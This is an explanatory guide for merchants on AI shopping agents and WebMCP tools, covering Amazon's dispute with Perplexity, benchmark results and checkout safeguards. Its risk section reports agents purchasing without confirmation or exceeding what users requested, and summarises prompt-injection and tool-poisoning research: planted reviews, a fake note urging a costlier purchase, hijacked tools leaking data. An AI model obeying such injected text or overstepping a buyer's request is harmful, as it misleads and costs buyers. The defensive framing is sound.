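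Besides Muse, Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲*, from the Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026), reported that Amazon blocked Grok Bot in mid-October. Elon Musk replied that users should have Grok Bot buy elsewhere, where it might find lower prices. He also promised that SpaceX would cover users' losses if the agent bought the wrong thing or leaked their card details.

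Amazon's power to keep shopping agents out through the courts is less certain than its ability to block them. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that ban on 4 August.

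The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Comet runs on the user's own machine. The user's browser contacts Amazon, while the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back. The court therefore treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the person gaining access, so Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity under the federal computer hacking law or its Californian counterpart. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

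Perplexity had argued that Amazon wanted to stifle AI rivals, while Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

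The ruling leaves merchants with technical blocks and terms of service as their two ways to refuse agents. It concerned a temporary ban, so it isn't a final judgment on the case, and courts in other parts of the country don't have to follow it. A court might also rule differently if the agent ran in a browser on its maker's servers, because the maker's computers would then contact the shop directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the decision as potentially giving AI developers "a measure of protection".

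Amazon can turn orders away because so many customers start their shopping there. If the mug shop blocks an agent, the agent will probably buy a mug from someone else. A small shop has better reasons to block agents from particular pages, such as one selling a limited release that bots would buy out. Merchants who want agents should read their terms of use, because standard terms often forbid automated access and could contradict the tools on the page.

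### Two merchants and the routes open to them

Suppose the mug shop is a two-person business in Ohio that ships only within the United States and already accepts PayPal. A second merchant sells invoicing software for $20 a month. Their options are quite different:

| Route | Mug shop | Invoicing software |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal's WebMCP tools | Yes, if PayPal accepts it into Store Sync | No; Store Sync excludes subscriptions and digital goods |
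| Store Sync orders in a chat | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Stripe Checkout with WebMCP | Yes, for the payment page | Probably, but test it with a subscription |
| Its own WebMCP tools | Yes | Yes |
| Direct connection through ACP or UCP | Best left to a platform or Stripe | Possible, but check how renewals work |
| Its own MCP server | Little benefit | Good fit |
| Blocking agents | Likely to lose sales | Perhaps on account and billing pages |

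The mug shop should begin with its catalog, because every route that helps agents find products needs one. It can then apply for Store Sync, which could bring in orders from chats as well as from agents on its own site. If PayPal turns it down or takes months to reply, the shop can add Stripe Checkout or write two or three tools, such as search and "add to cart". If it runs on Shopify, it already has most of this. Paying a developer to build UCP endpoints would be hard to justify with so little evidence of agent sales.

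The software company can't sell through Store Sync, so its own pages matter more. It could offer one tool that compares its plans and another that starts a free trial, then send the buyer to Stripe Checkout to pay. Many of its customers may already use AI agents for bookkeeping. An MCP server would still be useful to them after the sale, because their agents could also create invoices with it. Gaybrick's idea of machines buying from machines seems more plausible for this software than for mugs.

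Renewals are the difficult part. In Stripe's UCP card flow, the agent limits the token to the checkout total, and by default the token expires after an hour. Such a token could pay for the first month but not the second. Before offering this route, the company should ask Stripe how to get permission for later payments. It should also make sure the buyer sees the monthly price and renewal terms, either on one of the company's own screens or in the wallet, because an agent might mention only the $20 due today.

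## What the companies' speed and cost tests show

PayPal, Shopify and Stripe all report that agents buy faster on pages with WebMCP tools, and PayPal and Shopify also report lower model costs. A larger test by another company also found big savings, so it is believable that the tools save time and money. It is much less certain how much an agent would save in a particular shop, and none of the three companies has shown that agents complete more orders with the tools.

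| | PayPal | Shopify | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Buying a gift card in a test shop | A checkout | Paying on Stripe Checkout |
| Time with tools | About 50% less at the median | 62% less (10.3 seconds, down from 27.4) | 39% or 28% less, depending on the definition |
| Model cost with tools | 78% less | 58% less | Not given |
| Successful attempts | Not given | 60 of 60 with tools, 56 of 60 without | Not given |
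| Does the time include the buyer's approval? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### What each company measured

PayPal had an AI assistant buy the same gift card with and without its WebMCP tools. With the tools, the assistant made three tool calls instead of more than 30 steps through the shop's pages, and its model usage cost about 78% less.

The number of steps fell by about 90%, but the median time only halved, probably because some parts of a purchase, such as loading pages, take just as long with tools. PayPal calls the results "directional" and the benchmark small. It doesn't name the model or give the number of runs. A gift card is also easy to buy, since it usually has no size or colour to get wrong.

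Shopify's figures come from its Checkout team, according to *Why WebMCP matters* (Weiss, 2026). The agent's time fell from 27.4 seconds to 10.3, making it about 2.7 times as fast, and its cost fell by 58%, making it about 2.4 times cheaper. Shopify's engineering post gives these results and links to a separate post on X about the benchmark, but doesn't name the model, describe the order or define a successful attempt.

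Stripe advertises "39% faster checkout for agents using WebMCP" on its product page. As with its CAPTCHA figure, it gives no method, baseline or sample size there. The figure could also mean either 39% less time or 39% more speed. If a checkout used to take an agent 100 seconds, 39% less time would bring it down to 61 seconds, while 39% more speed would bring it down to about 72 seconds (100/1.39), which is 28% less time.

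The savings in model cost go to the company that runs the agent, or to its user. The merchant benefits only if cheaper, faster agents bring it more completed orders.

### Whether the tools make purchases more reliable

Of the three companies, only Shopify has published a success rate. Chance could easily explain the apparent improvement from four failures to none.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows how easily. Suppose the tools make no difference, so that the same four attempts out of 120 would have failed either way. The probability that all four happen to be among the 60 attempts without tools is:

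(60/120) × (59/119) × (58/118) × (57/117) ≈ 0.059

The probability that all four failures are among the 60 attempts with tools is the same, so a split this uneven, in either direction, has a probability of about 0.12. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they treat a difference as established. With 60 attempts with tools and 60 without, Shopify would have needed six failures in one group and none in the other to meet that threshold.

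Shopify's result doesn't show that the tools are useless, either. Sixty successes in 60 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and four failures in 60 with a rate between about 2% and 16%. A test twice the size could settle whether the tools help. If the same pattern continued, with eight failures against none in 120 attempts each way, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance would fall to about 0.007.

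These calculations assume that the attempts were independent. If Shopify repeated one order 60 times, a single awkward form field could have caused all four failures, and other shops might never have the problem.

### Why the three results can't be ranked

The tests are too different to show that PayPal's tools save the most money and Shopify's the most time, as the table might suggest. PayPal's assistant made a purchase in a storefront, Shopify tested a checkout, and Stripe's figure covers its own payment page. A longer task has more clicks for tools to replace, so equally good tools can save more on it.

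The baseline matters just as much, because "browser automation" covers very different agents. Nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026) tested ten agent setups on 49 tasks across eight websites in August. At the median, WebMCP agents were 3.3 times cheaper than an agent that read the accessibility tree and 11 times cheaper than one that read both the page's code and screenshots. Cost also varied with the model. Among agents that worked only from screenshots, the median cost per task was $0.020 with a Gemini model and $0.108 with a Claude model, a larger gap than PayPal found between agents with and without tools.

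In the Mannheim study of simulated shops, Steiner and colleagues turned off screenshots for their baseline clicking agent because adding them had reduced performance in earlier experiments.

The companies may also have stopped timing at different points. PayPal describes its result as end-to-end checkout completion, but its agent stops at the handoff. Shopify's 10.3 seconds would leave a buyer little time to read a total and confirm the order, so its testers probably automated the approval or left it out. On Stripe Checkout, an approval in Link could take longer than all the agent's steps combined.

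If a buyer took an extra 20 seconds to approve the order in Shopify's test, the total time would be 30.3 seconds with tools and 47.4 seconds without them. The agent would still save 17 seconds, but the saving would drop from 62% to 36%, close to Stripe's 39%.

### A larger test, and a purchase the tools couldn't complete

Nekuda's test is much more detailed than the payment companies' tests. It covers 2,352 runs, which cost about $176, and Nekuda published the request, the pass rule and the results for almost every task. But Nekuda isn't a neutral tester. Its main product manages websites' WebMCP tools, according to an interview it gave to AWN, which covers the agentic web.

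The WebMCP agents passed 97% of their attempts, while the success rates of the other setups ranged from 84% to 94%. The savings grew with the length of the task. In this table, a setup has solved a task if it passed most of its attempts, and each task counts once for each of the five setups with tools and the five without:

| Type of task | Solved with WebMCP | Solved without | Cost advantage | Speed advantage |
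|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question, 1–2 steps | 105 of 105 | 92 of 105 | 6.0 times | 3.2 times |
| Short action, 3–5 steps | 80 of 80 | 75 of 80 | 7.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Long action, 6–10 steps | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 10.4 times | 4.8 times |
| Transaction, 8–15 steps | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 11.7 times | 8.5 times |

The growing cost advantage is unsurprising, since each extra step gives an agent without tools another page to process. Weiss quotes larger numbers from Nekuda, including "up to 47x cheaper". That figure describes the most favourable comparison, so the medians are a better guide to a typical task.

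The last row matters most for a shop, and it is the only one in which the WebMCP agents did worse. One of its four tasks was to buy a black T-shirt in size L from a demo shop, as a guest, with a test payment method. The WebMCP agents failed all 21 attempts, while the agents without tools passed 14 of 27, including all nine attempts by screenshot agents with GPT and Gemini models. Another task was to register two people for an event. Every attempt passed, and the median times were 10 to 18 seconds with tools and 47 to 121 seconds without.

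Nekuda does not explain the failures. The shop's tools seem a likelier cause than the models, since all five WebMCP setups easily filled a cart in the same shop but failed at checkout, where the merchant gets paid. A checkout tool may have been missing or broken.

The failed attempts ended after about 12 to 23 seconds, while the two setups that always placed the order took 83 and 143 seconds. Nekuda appears to include failed attempts in its medians, so some of the speed advantage for transactions comes from agents that never placed an order.

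Some of the pass rules are also loose. To pass the T-shirt purchase task, an agent only had to leave one order in the shop's database. To pass a simpler task, adding a black T-shirt in size M to the cart, it only had to leave one cart there. An agent that chose the wrong colour could have passed both.

### When tools cost more than they save

Other research shows that tools don't always make agents more efficient. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) compared three systems for building web agents, with and without tools, on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. Adding tools generally increased the number of tokens the agents used. With tools, WALT needed fewer steps, SkillWeaver needed about the same number, and Hybrid-Agent needed more.

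WALT had only a few tools per website, most of them fairly simple, while Hybrid-Agent had a very large library that the model had to search. Language models wrote some of the tools, and many of those weren't very useful. A shop that writes tools for its own pages should do better, but it would still be wise to keep the list short.

*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compared MCP tools with typed commands that gave agents the same abilities. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the model Qwen3-14B made 57.1 calls per task with MCP and 46.9 with commands. Each call used about 4,500 tokens either way, so MCP used roughly a fifth more tokens in total. In another setting, MCP cut the calls from 14.2 to 9.6 and the tokens per call from 4,260 to 3,230, which almost halved total tokens. These results show how much the effect of a structured interface can depend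 on the task, though the comparison didn't involve WebMCP.

The 2025 paper *webMCP* describes a separate proposal with the same name as the browser standard, so its results are easy to mistake for a test of the standard. In a benchmark of 1,890 model calls, that proposal used 67.6% fewer tokens but had mixed results on speed.

### A test a merchant could run

A merchant can learn more about its own shop by giving one agent the same tasks with the tools on and off. The model, browser, starting page and wording of the request should stay the same. Each attempt should start in a fresh session, with payments in test mode. Attempts should alternate between tools on and tools off, so that a slow server or a model update affects both sides equally.

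The tasks should include some in which the right result is no order. The mug shop could use these five:

| Request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Buy two blue mugs | An order for two blue mugs |
| Buy a mug that holds at least 12 oz and costs under $15 | An order for one mug that fits |
| Add two blue mugs to a cart that already holds a teapot, then buy everything | An order for two mugs and the teapot |
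| Buy a blue mug when blue is sold out | No order; the agent tells the buyer |
| Send a mug to an address outside the delivery area | No order; the agent explains why |

An agent may ignore the tools and click through the pages instead. The merchant should log how often this happens but still count those attempts as "tools on", because real customers' agents may do the same.

If the merchant runs each task 20 times with tools and 20 times without, it will have 100 attempts of each kind, or 200 in total. This gives it a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 80% to 95%. Detecting a rise from 93% to 99% would take about 200 attempts with tools and 200 without. At Nekuda's median costs for the T-shirt purchase, 100 attempts without tools would cost between $16 and $82 in model fees, and 100 with tools would cost only a few dollars.

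The merchant should decide how to count the results before it starts:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Completed orders | Paid test orders that match the request, as a share of attempts that should end in an order |
| Wrong items | Orders with the wrong product, version or quantity, plus any order that shouldn't exist |
| Time | Median time from the request to the handoff for correct orders, with the buyer's approval timed separately |
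| Cost | Model cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of correct orders |
| Abandonment at the handoff | Buyers who reach the approval step but don't pay, as a share of all who reach it |

Dividing the total cost by the number of correct orders keeps cheap failures from looking like savings. In Nekuda's T-shirt task, the agent that read both code and screenshots cost about $0.82 per attempt and succeeded in four of six attempts, so each successful purchase cost roughly $1.23. The WebMCP agents cost one to four cents per attempt, but none of them managed to buy a T-shirt.

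Choosing the agent is harder. Weiss writes that developers can test their tools with plain models, for instance through a framework called webmcp-evals, but they can't yet test them with real agents that have the full harness, system prompt and security checks. The merchant can use the framework to check that a model picks the right tool, then run the 200 purchases with a browser agent controlled by a script. It should then repeat a few purchases by hand in an agent its customers use, such as the browser in the ChatGPT desktop app.

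Measuring how often buyers abandon orders at the handoff requires real buyers, because a tester will always approve the order. Once the scripted test goes well, the merchant could turn the tools on for a random half of visits to the live shop. In both groups, it would record each agent order that reaches the approval step and whether the buyer pays within a day. Many shops will need months to collect enough orders. With 100 handoffs in each group, even a difference between 30 and 20 abandoned orders could be due to chance.

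The shop also has to recognise agents when the tools are off, and it can do this reliably only for agents that identify themselves. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the group developing WebMCP was still discussing in August how a site could find out whether users had achieved what they wanted. Farolino suggested that sites could register an address to receive reports on this, through a system separate from WebMCP.

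A low abandonment rate isn't always good, since buyers should cancel an order when the agent has chosen the wrong item. The merchant could ask buyers why they canceled, with "wrong item" and "wrong total" among the choices. If many pick one of these, the fault is probably in the tools or the catalog, and a simpler approval screen would only let more wrong orders through.

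## What can go wrong with agent purchases, and the safeguards

An agent purchase can go wrong at any step, from the shop's list of tools to the payment. The buyer's final approval protects well against a payment they never agreed to, but less well against a wrong order, because people often approve an agent's work without noticing its mistakes. The shop therefore has to prevent or catch most errors before the approval screen.

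### Misleading tools

A tool can mislead an agent by accident. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a Microsoft presentation (Huang, 2025), gives the example of a shopping tool named "finalizeCart", which could mean reviewing the cart or completing the purchase. A buyer who only wanted to see the cart might end up with an order, and the shop and the agent's maker could each blame the other.

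The shop can avoid this by offering two tools, such as `view_cart` and `place_order`, and setting `consequentialHint` on the second. Chrome for Developers (2026) also advises giving each tool a single function and avoiding overlapping tools. The server still shouldn't accept an order just because an agent called the right tool.

A fraudulent shop can deliberately describe a tool as a catalog search and make it do something else, because an agent reads the tool's description but not its code. A false `readOnlyHint` adds to the danger because, as the WebMCP group's own *Security privacy questionnaire* acknowledges, the hint may cause an agent to skip a confirmation step. Buyers have little chance of noticing, since the browser gives no visible sign that a site offers tools, according to the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group's notes on an early draft.

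A legitimate shop's page can also contain a malicious tool. Most shops load scripts from advertising and analytics companies, and a hacked script can register tools the same way PayPal's SDK does.

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested such attacks on four tasks, one of them a shop checkout. They used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and averaged the results:

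| What the hostile script did | Runs in which the agent sent data to the attacker | Runs in which the agent finished the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced one of the site's tools | 94% | 18% |
| Took a tool's name before the site could register it | 100% | 17% |
| Added a tool with a misleading description | 59% | 81% |

The third attack succeeded less often but would be harder to notice, because the user usually got what they had asked for. The first two may also be harder to notice in practice than in the test, where the researchers' fake tools tended to stall the task. A real attacker's tools could return a plausible result.

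Two simple defences stopped all the data loss, even though the agents still called the hostile tools in most attempts. One defence refused a second tool with the same name from a different source, and the other limited what data third-party tools could receive. The test used a script that imitates WebMCP, so the results in Chrome itself could differ.

These defences depend on knowing which company registered a tool, but WebMCP doesn't identify the company behind each script on a page. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *WebMCP-Phalanx* that scripts on the same page all share the site's identity, so the browser can't tell the shop's code from the advertiser's. Yoav Weiss of Shopify had already raised the problem with the community group, and it was on the agenda in April, according to W3C minutes. In May, the group still had no draft of a formal threat model, which sets out the attacks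 a design must withstand (W3C minutes, 2026).

For now, merchants should keep unnecessary scripts off any page with cart or checkout tools. They should also compare the tools on the live page with the list they expect. If one of the shop's tools fails to register because its name is already in use, the cause could be an accidental clash or an attack, so the shop should log the error and investigate. These steps won't help if an attacker compromises a script the shop needs.

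### Tools that collect too much personal data

An agent may know the buyer's clothing size, address and browsing history before it reaches the shop. In an example from the WebMCP proposal, which Huang quotes, an agent supplies a dress size that the buyer never mentioned. This saves the buyer a question, but a shop could exploit it by adding fields for age, pregnancy and location to a dress search that would otherwise take only size and price. The agent may then give the shop private facts about someone who hasn't signed in. The buyer sees nothing wrong because the search still works.

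The *Security privacy questionnaire* describes this as a challenge for the companies that make agents. Chrome for Developers (2026) suggests that they use a second model to check each planned call and allow personal data only when the tool strictly needs it. The risk depends on the agent. In one of the June tests by Lee and colleagues, input descriptions that invited the agent to share sensitive details worked every time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and never on the other two models.

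An honest shop can also collect more data than it needs, for example by copying every field from an old form into a tool's input. The mug shop's search needs only a few words and perhaps a maximum price. A postcode is often enough for a shipping estimate, and the full address can wait until checkout. The shop should check its logs too, since they may store everything an agent sends.

Tools can also reveal data through their results. For example, a tool that lists a customer's favourite products discloses their tastes, even though it changes nothing. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends making such a tool available only to other sites that the shop would share the data with directly.

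Even with a minimal tool, an agent can reveal personal details by typing "gift for my pregnant wife" into the search field. An agent may also carry information from one site to another, which the questionnaire lists as a risk of any agent that visits several sites. The draft's section on this risk was still marked unfinished.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text where an AI agent will read it, to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. It can work because a language model receives the buyer's request and the shop's text as one sequence, without a firm boundary between instructions and information. In a shop, the injected text might be in a tool's description, a customer review, a marketplace seller's listing or the result of a tool call.

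In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted such text in the reviews, ratings and product details of a simulated shop. They tested two browser agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Attacks against the buyer, such as unwanted purchases and leaks of personal information, worked about half the time. They usually didn't stop the agent from completing the buyer's original task, so a completed order is poor evidence that no attack succeeded.

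An injection can also cause what looks like an ordinary shopping mistake. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper on a public attack competition, includes a product page with a fake developer's note. The note urged the agent to buy a three-pack instead of a single pack without telling the buyer. In one published attempt, the agent ignored the note and followed the buyer's request.

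Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Prompt injection may soon be a minor problem for buyers who use the best agents, but shops don't choose their customers' agents, and some of those agents will run on older or cheaper models.

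Even when a payment is secure, a merchant can manipulate which product the agent buys. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) examined Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses digital signatures to protect agent purchases. It showed that a merchant could move a product to the top of the agent's ranking by hiding instructions in the product's description. The attacker needed no access to signatures or payment details, so the buyer could end up with a properly signed payment for a product the attacker had chosen.

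A shop can make injection harder in several ways:

- It can set `untrustedContentHint` on any tool that returns reviews or sellers' text.
- It can return reviews through a separate tool, so that an agent checking a price doesn't have to read them.
- It can keep results short. Chrome for Developers suggests at most 1,500 characters per result.
- It can leave sales instructions such as "always recommend this mug first" out of its own descriptions, since an agent's filter could reasonably treat them as an attack.

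The remaining safeguards depend on the agent. For Chrome, Google has announced a separate model that vets the agent's actions without seeing untrusted page content. Google is also limiting the agent to sites relevant to the task and asking the user to confirm critical steps.

The August prototype from Lee and colleagues uses a similar split. A model that can't call tools inspects the text first, and a second model acts on what passes. The prototype blocked all 80 attacks in tool descriptions and 78 of 80 in returned text. The two that succeeded named the tools, which led the agent to call them before the inspection had finished.

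None of these measures can detect a false review. A review that says an 8 oz mug holds 12 oz contains no instruction to block, so the shop should give the capacity in its own product data. Huang warns that the site can also be attacked, through instructions in the text sent to its tools. This matters if the shop uses its own AI to answer customers' questions.

### Wrong items and quantities

Agents also choose the wrong product when no one is attacking them. *HarnessX* (2026), a paper on improving the software around agents, classified an agent's failures in WebShop, a simulated shop. In 46% of the failures, the agent picked the wrong product, often because it settled on a weak match before comparing alternatives. In another 17%, the product was close but had the wrong size, sleeve length or other detail.

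Some agents also buy too early. *ShopSimulator* (2026) found that nearly 80% of Claude 4 Sonnet's errors at the buying step were purchases made without confirming the details or after the simulated shopper had said no. Newer, better models should make fewer such mistakes, but a shop still shouldn't rely on the agent alone to check whether the buyer has agreed.

An agent that gets prices right can still describe products inaccurately. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tested eight fairly small models as shopping assistants. Two made errors about numbers such as prices and stock at the same rate, but one made four times as many unsupported claims about product features as the other. A buyer who checks only the total would miss those claims.

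The cart tool can prevent some mistakes by refusing any request that doesn't specify an exact version and quantity. When it accepts a request, it should return both in words, for example "Stoneware Mug, Blue, 12 oz, quantity 2", so that the agent can compare the result with the request. These checks catch a missing colour, but the shop will still accept the order if the agent has misunderstood the shopper, for example by wrongly assuming that "the usual mugs" means blue ones.

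### Changed prices and repeated orders

A cart that an agent fills correctly can be wrong by the time the buyer approves it, because prices and stock change. Choosing a different size can also change the price. *SkillRL* (2026), a paper on training agents, lists failing to notice this as a common shopping error and recommends that agents check the price again after every change of option.

The shop should recalculate the cart just before taking payment. If the total differs from the one the buyer approved, the shop should ask them to approve the new total. This protects the buyer from paying an amount they didn't approve, but the agent could still have told them the wrong price earlier in the conversation.

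A lost connection can also lead to a repeated order when an agent uses tools on the page. According to the *Security privacy questionnaire*, if a page disconnects during a call, the browser should tell its agent that the call failed. The shop may already have accepted the order. The back button is also a risk because the browser can restore an earlier page with its tools, including one that places an order.

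A server function like this one, for an invented shop, deals with both problems:

```js
async function placeOrder(checkoutId) {
  const earlier = await orders.findByCheckout(checkoutId);
  if (earlier) return earlier;       // repeated call: same order

  // Current price, stock, shipping and tax
  const cart = await recalculate(checkoutId);
  if (!cart.inStock || cart.total !== cart.approvedTotal) {
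    return { error: 'The cart has changed', code: 'REVIEW_AGAIN', cart };
  }
  return await orders.createOnce(checkoutId, cart);
}
```

The approved total has to come from the shop's or payment company's record, because an agent could send any number. `createOnce` must reserve the checkout number in the database before it charges the buyer. Otherwise, two simultaneous calls could both find no earlier order and both charge the buyer.

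This doesn't stop an agent from starting a second checkout for the same mugs. The shop could compare each new order with the customer's recent ones and ask about an identical order placed within a few minutes. It shouldn't cancel the second order automatically, since some customers do want both.

### What the buyer's approval can catch

Requiring the buyer's approval prevents an agent from paying without consent only if the approval applies to a particular order and requires something the agent can't supply, such as the buyer's passkey. Even then, the buyer may approve a cart that the agent got wrong.

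Several studies suggest that people overlook mistakes even when an agent shows them its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who were given a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had serious effects. The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate.

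*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between confidence and accuracy among 36 people who checked an agent's computer code. Participants often missed hidden defects while feeling very sure of their judgment, but readily identified faulty work when a test visibly failed. Code is harder to check than a shopping cart, but a blue mug in place of a green one is also a hidden defect, because nothing on the screen marks it as wrong.

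The closest evidence to everyday shopping comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including spending money and sending messages. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. Across that group, the agent carried out 148 unrequested actions, 133 of which participants had personally approved.

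Yan's figures imply that about 60% of the unrequested actions went through in the group with rules, and about 40% in the group that approved each action separately. Participants weren't risking their own money, so real shoppers may be more careful. Even so, merchants shouldn't expect an approval screen to catch every wrong order.

Supervision helps with some problems. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. They often avoided them by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, which protects the buyer but can lose the shop a sale. Some also missed actions because they had to watch the agent's plan and the web page at the same time.

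The review screen should therefore make mistakes easy to see. The mug shop could show a photo, the colour, the capacity and the quantity next to the total, and highlight anything that changed after the agent filled the cart. The merchant should also make a test purchase to check whether the payment company's window names the items or shows only an amount. An immediate confirmation email with a photo and a simple way to cancel gives the buyer a second chance to catch a mistake before the shop ships the order.

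### Fraud, disputes and who pays

Fraud screening has to deal with speed as well as identity, because an agent can call a tool far faster than a person can click. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group noted that the early draft defined no standard way to limit how fast agents call tools. A criminal could use a payment tool to test stolen cards or a coupon tool to guess discount codes. The server should limit failed attempts by account, card and checkout, whether they come through a tool or the ordinary page. These limits won't stop a single normal-looking purchase with a stolen card.

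PayPal offers merchants some reassurance but few details. On its agentic commerce page, PayPal says that it brings fraud protection to AI shopping, along with Purchase Protection for buyers and Seller Protection for merchants. The page doesn't explain how the two programmes apply when a buyer approves an order and later finds that the agent chose the wrong item. Before relying on them, a merchant should read the current terms and ask PayPal for written answers to these questions:

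- Does Seller Protection cover an order that an agent started through a WebMCP tool?
- If the buyer approved the payment but the agent picked the wrong product, how does PayPal classify the complaint?
- Do the answers change if the buyer approved the order in a chat instead of on PayPal's own screen?
- Which records does the merchant have to keep?

A buyer who paid by card may also ask the bank to reverse the payment, which is known as a chargeback. Kaliski warns that an agent can pass on the details of an order incorrectly, and that this raises the risk of disputes and chargebacks even when the payment itself is secure. Good records help the merchant respond, but each kind has a gap:

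| Buyer's complaint | Useful records | What they may not show |
|---|---|---|
| "I never approved this" | The time and method of the buyer's login and approval | Whether an agent pressed the button in a signed-in browser |
| "The agent chose the wrong mug" | The agent's request, the item the tool returned and the review screen | What the buyer originally asked the agent to buy |
| "The price was lower" | The total at approval and at payment | What price the agent gave the buyer |
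| "I paid twice" | The checkout number and time of each order | Whether the buyer meant to place both |

The second complaint is the hardest to settle because the shop normally doesn't see the buyer's conversation with the agent, which would show who made the mistake. The agent's maker holds that conversation. Huang asks who is accountable when an agent misreads a tool but does not answer the question. The WebMCP questionnaire states that the specification has no binding guidance against the misuse of tools for sensitive operations such as purchases, so it doesn't help the merchant either.

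The merchant is likely to bear the loss at first, because refunds and reversed payments come out of its account, and it may have no contract with the agent's maker that would let it recover the money. An agent company can choose to cover losses, as Elon Musk promised SpaceX would for Grok Bot users, but his promise did not include merchants.

A small shop should therefore decide in advance how to handle agents' mistakes. Accepting a return of two $12 mugs will often cost less than arguing over them. A shop that sells furniture or made-to-order goods has more to lose, so it could require the buyer to confirm the size and colour personally before starting work.

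### Checklist for cart and checkout tools

Before turning the tools on for customers, a merchant should be able to confirm each of these points:

- **Purpose:** Each tool does one thing, and its name makes clear whether it places an order.
- **Length:** Tool and input names have at most 30 characters, tool descriptions 500 and input descriptions 150, as Chrome for Developers recommends.
- **Hints:** Only tools that change nothing have `readOnlyHint`. Tools that place orders have `consequentialHint`, and tools that return other people's text have `untrustedContentHint`.
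- **Personal data:** Search and cart tools don't ask for personal details they don't need.
- **Scripts:** The live page has only the expected tools, and the shop gets an alert if one fails to register.
- **Items:** The cart tool requires an exact version and quantity, and returns both in plain words.
- **Totals:** The server checks price, stock, shipping and tax just before payment, and asks for new approval if the total has changed.
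- **Repeats:** One checkout can produce only one order, even if two calls arrive together.
- **Approval:** The final step needs something only the buyer can provide, and the buyer sees the items as well as the total.
- **Limits:** The server restricts repeated attempts to use cards and discount codes.
- **Records:** The shop can match each order to the tool calls and the approval behind it.
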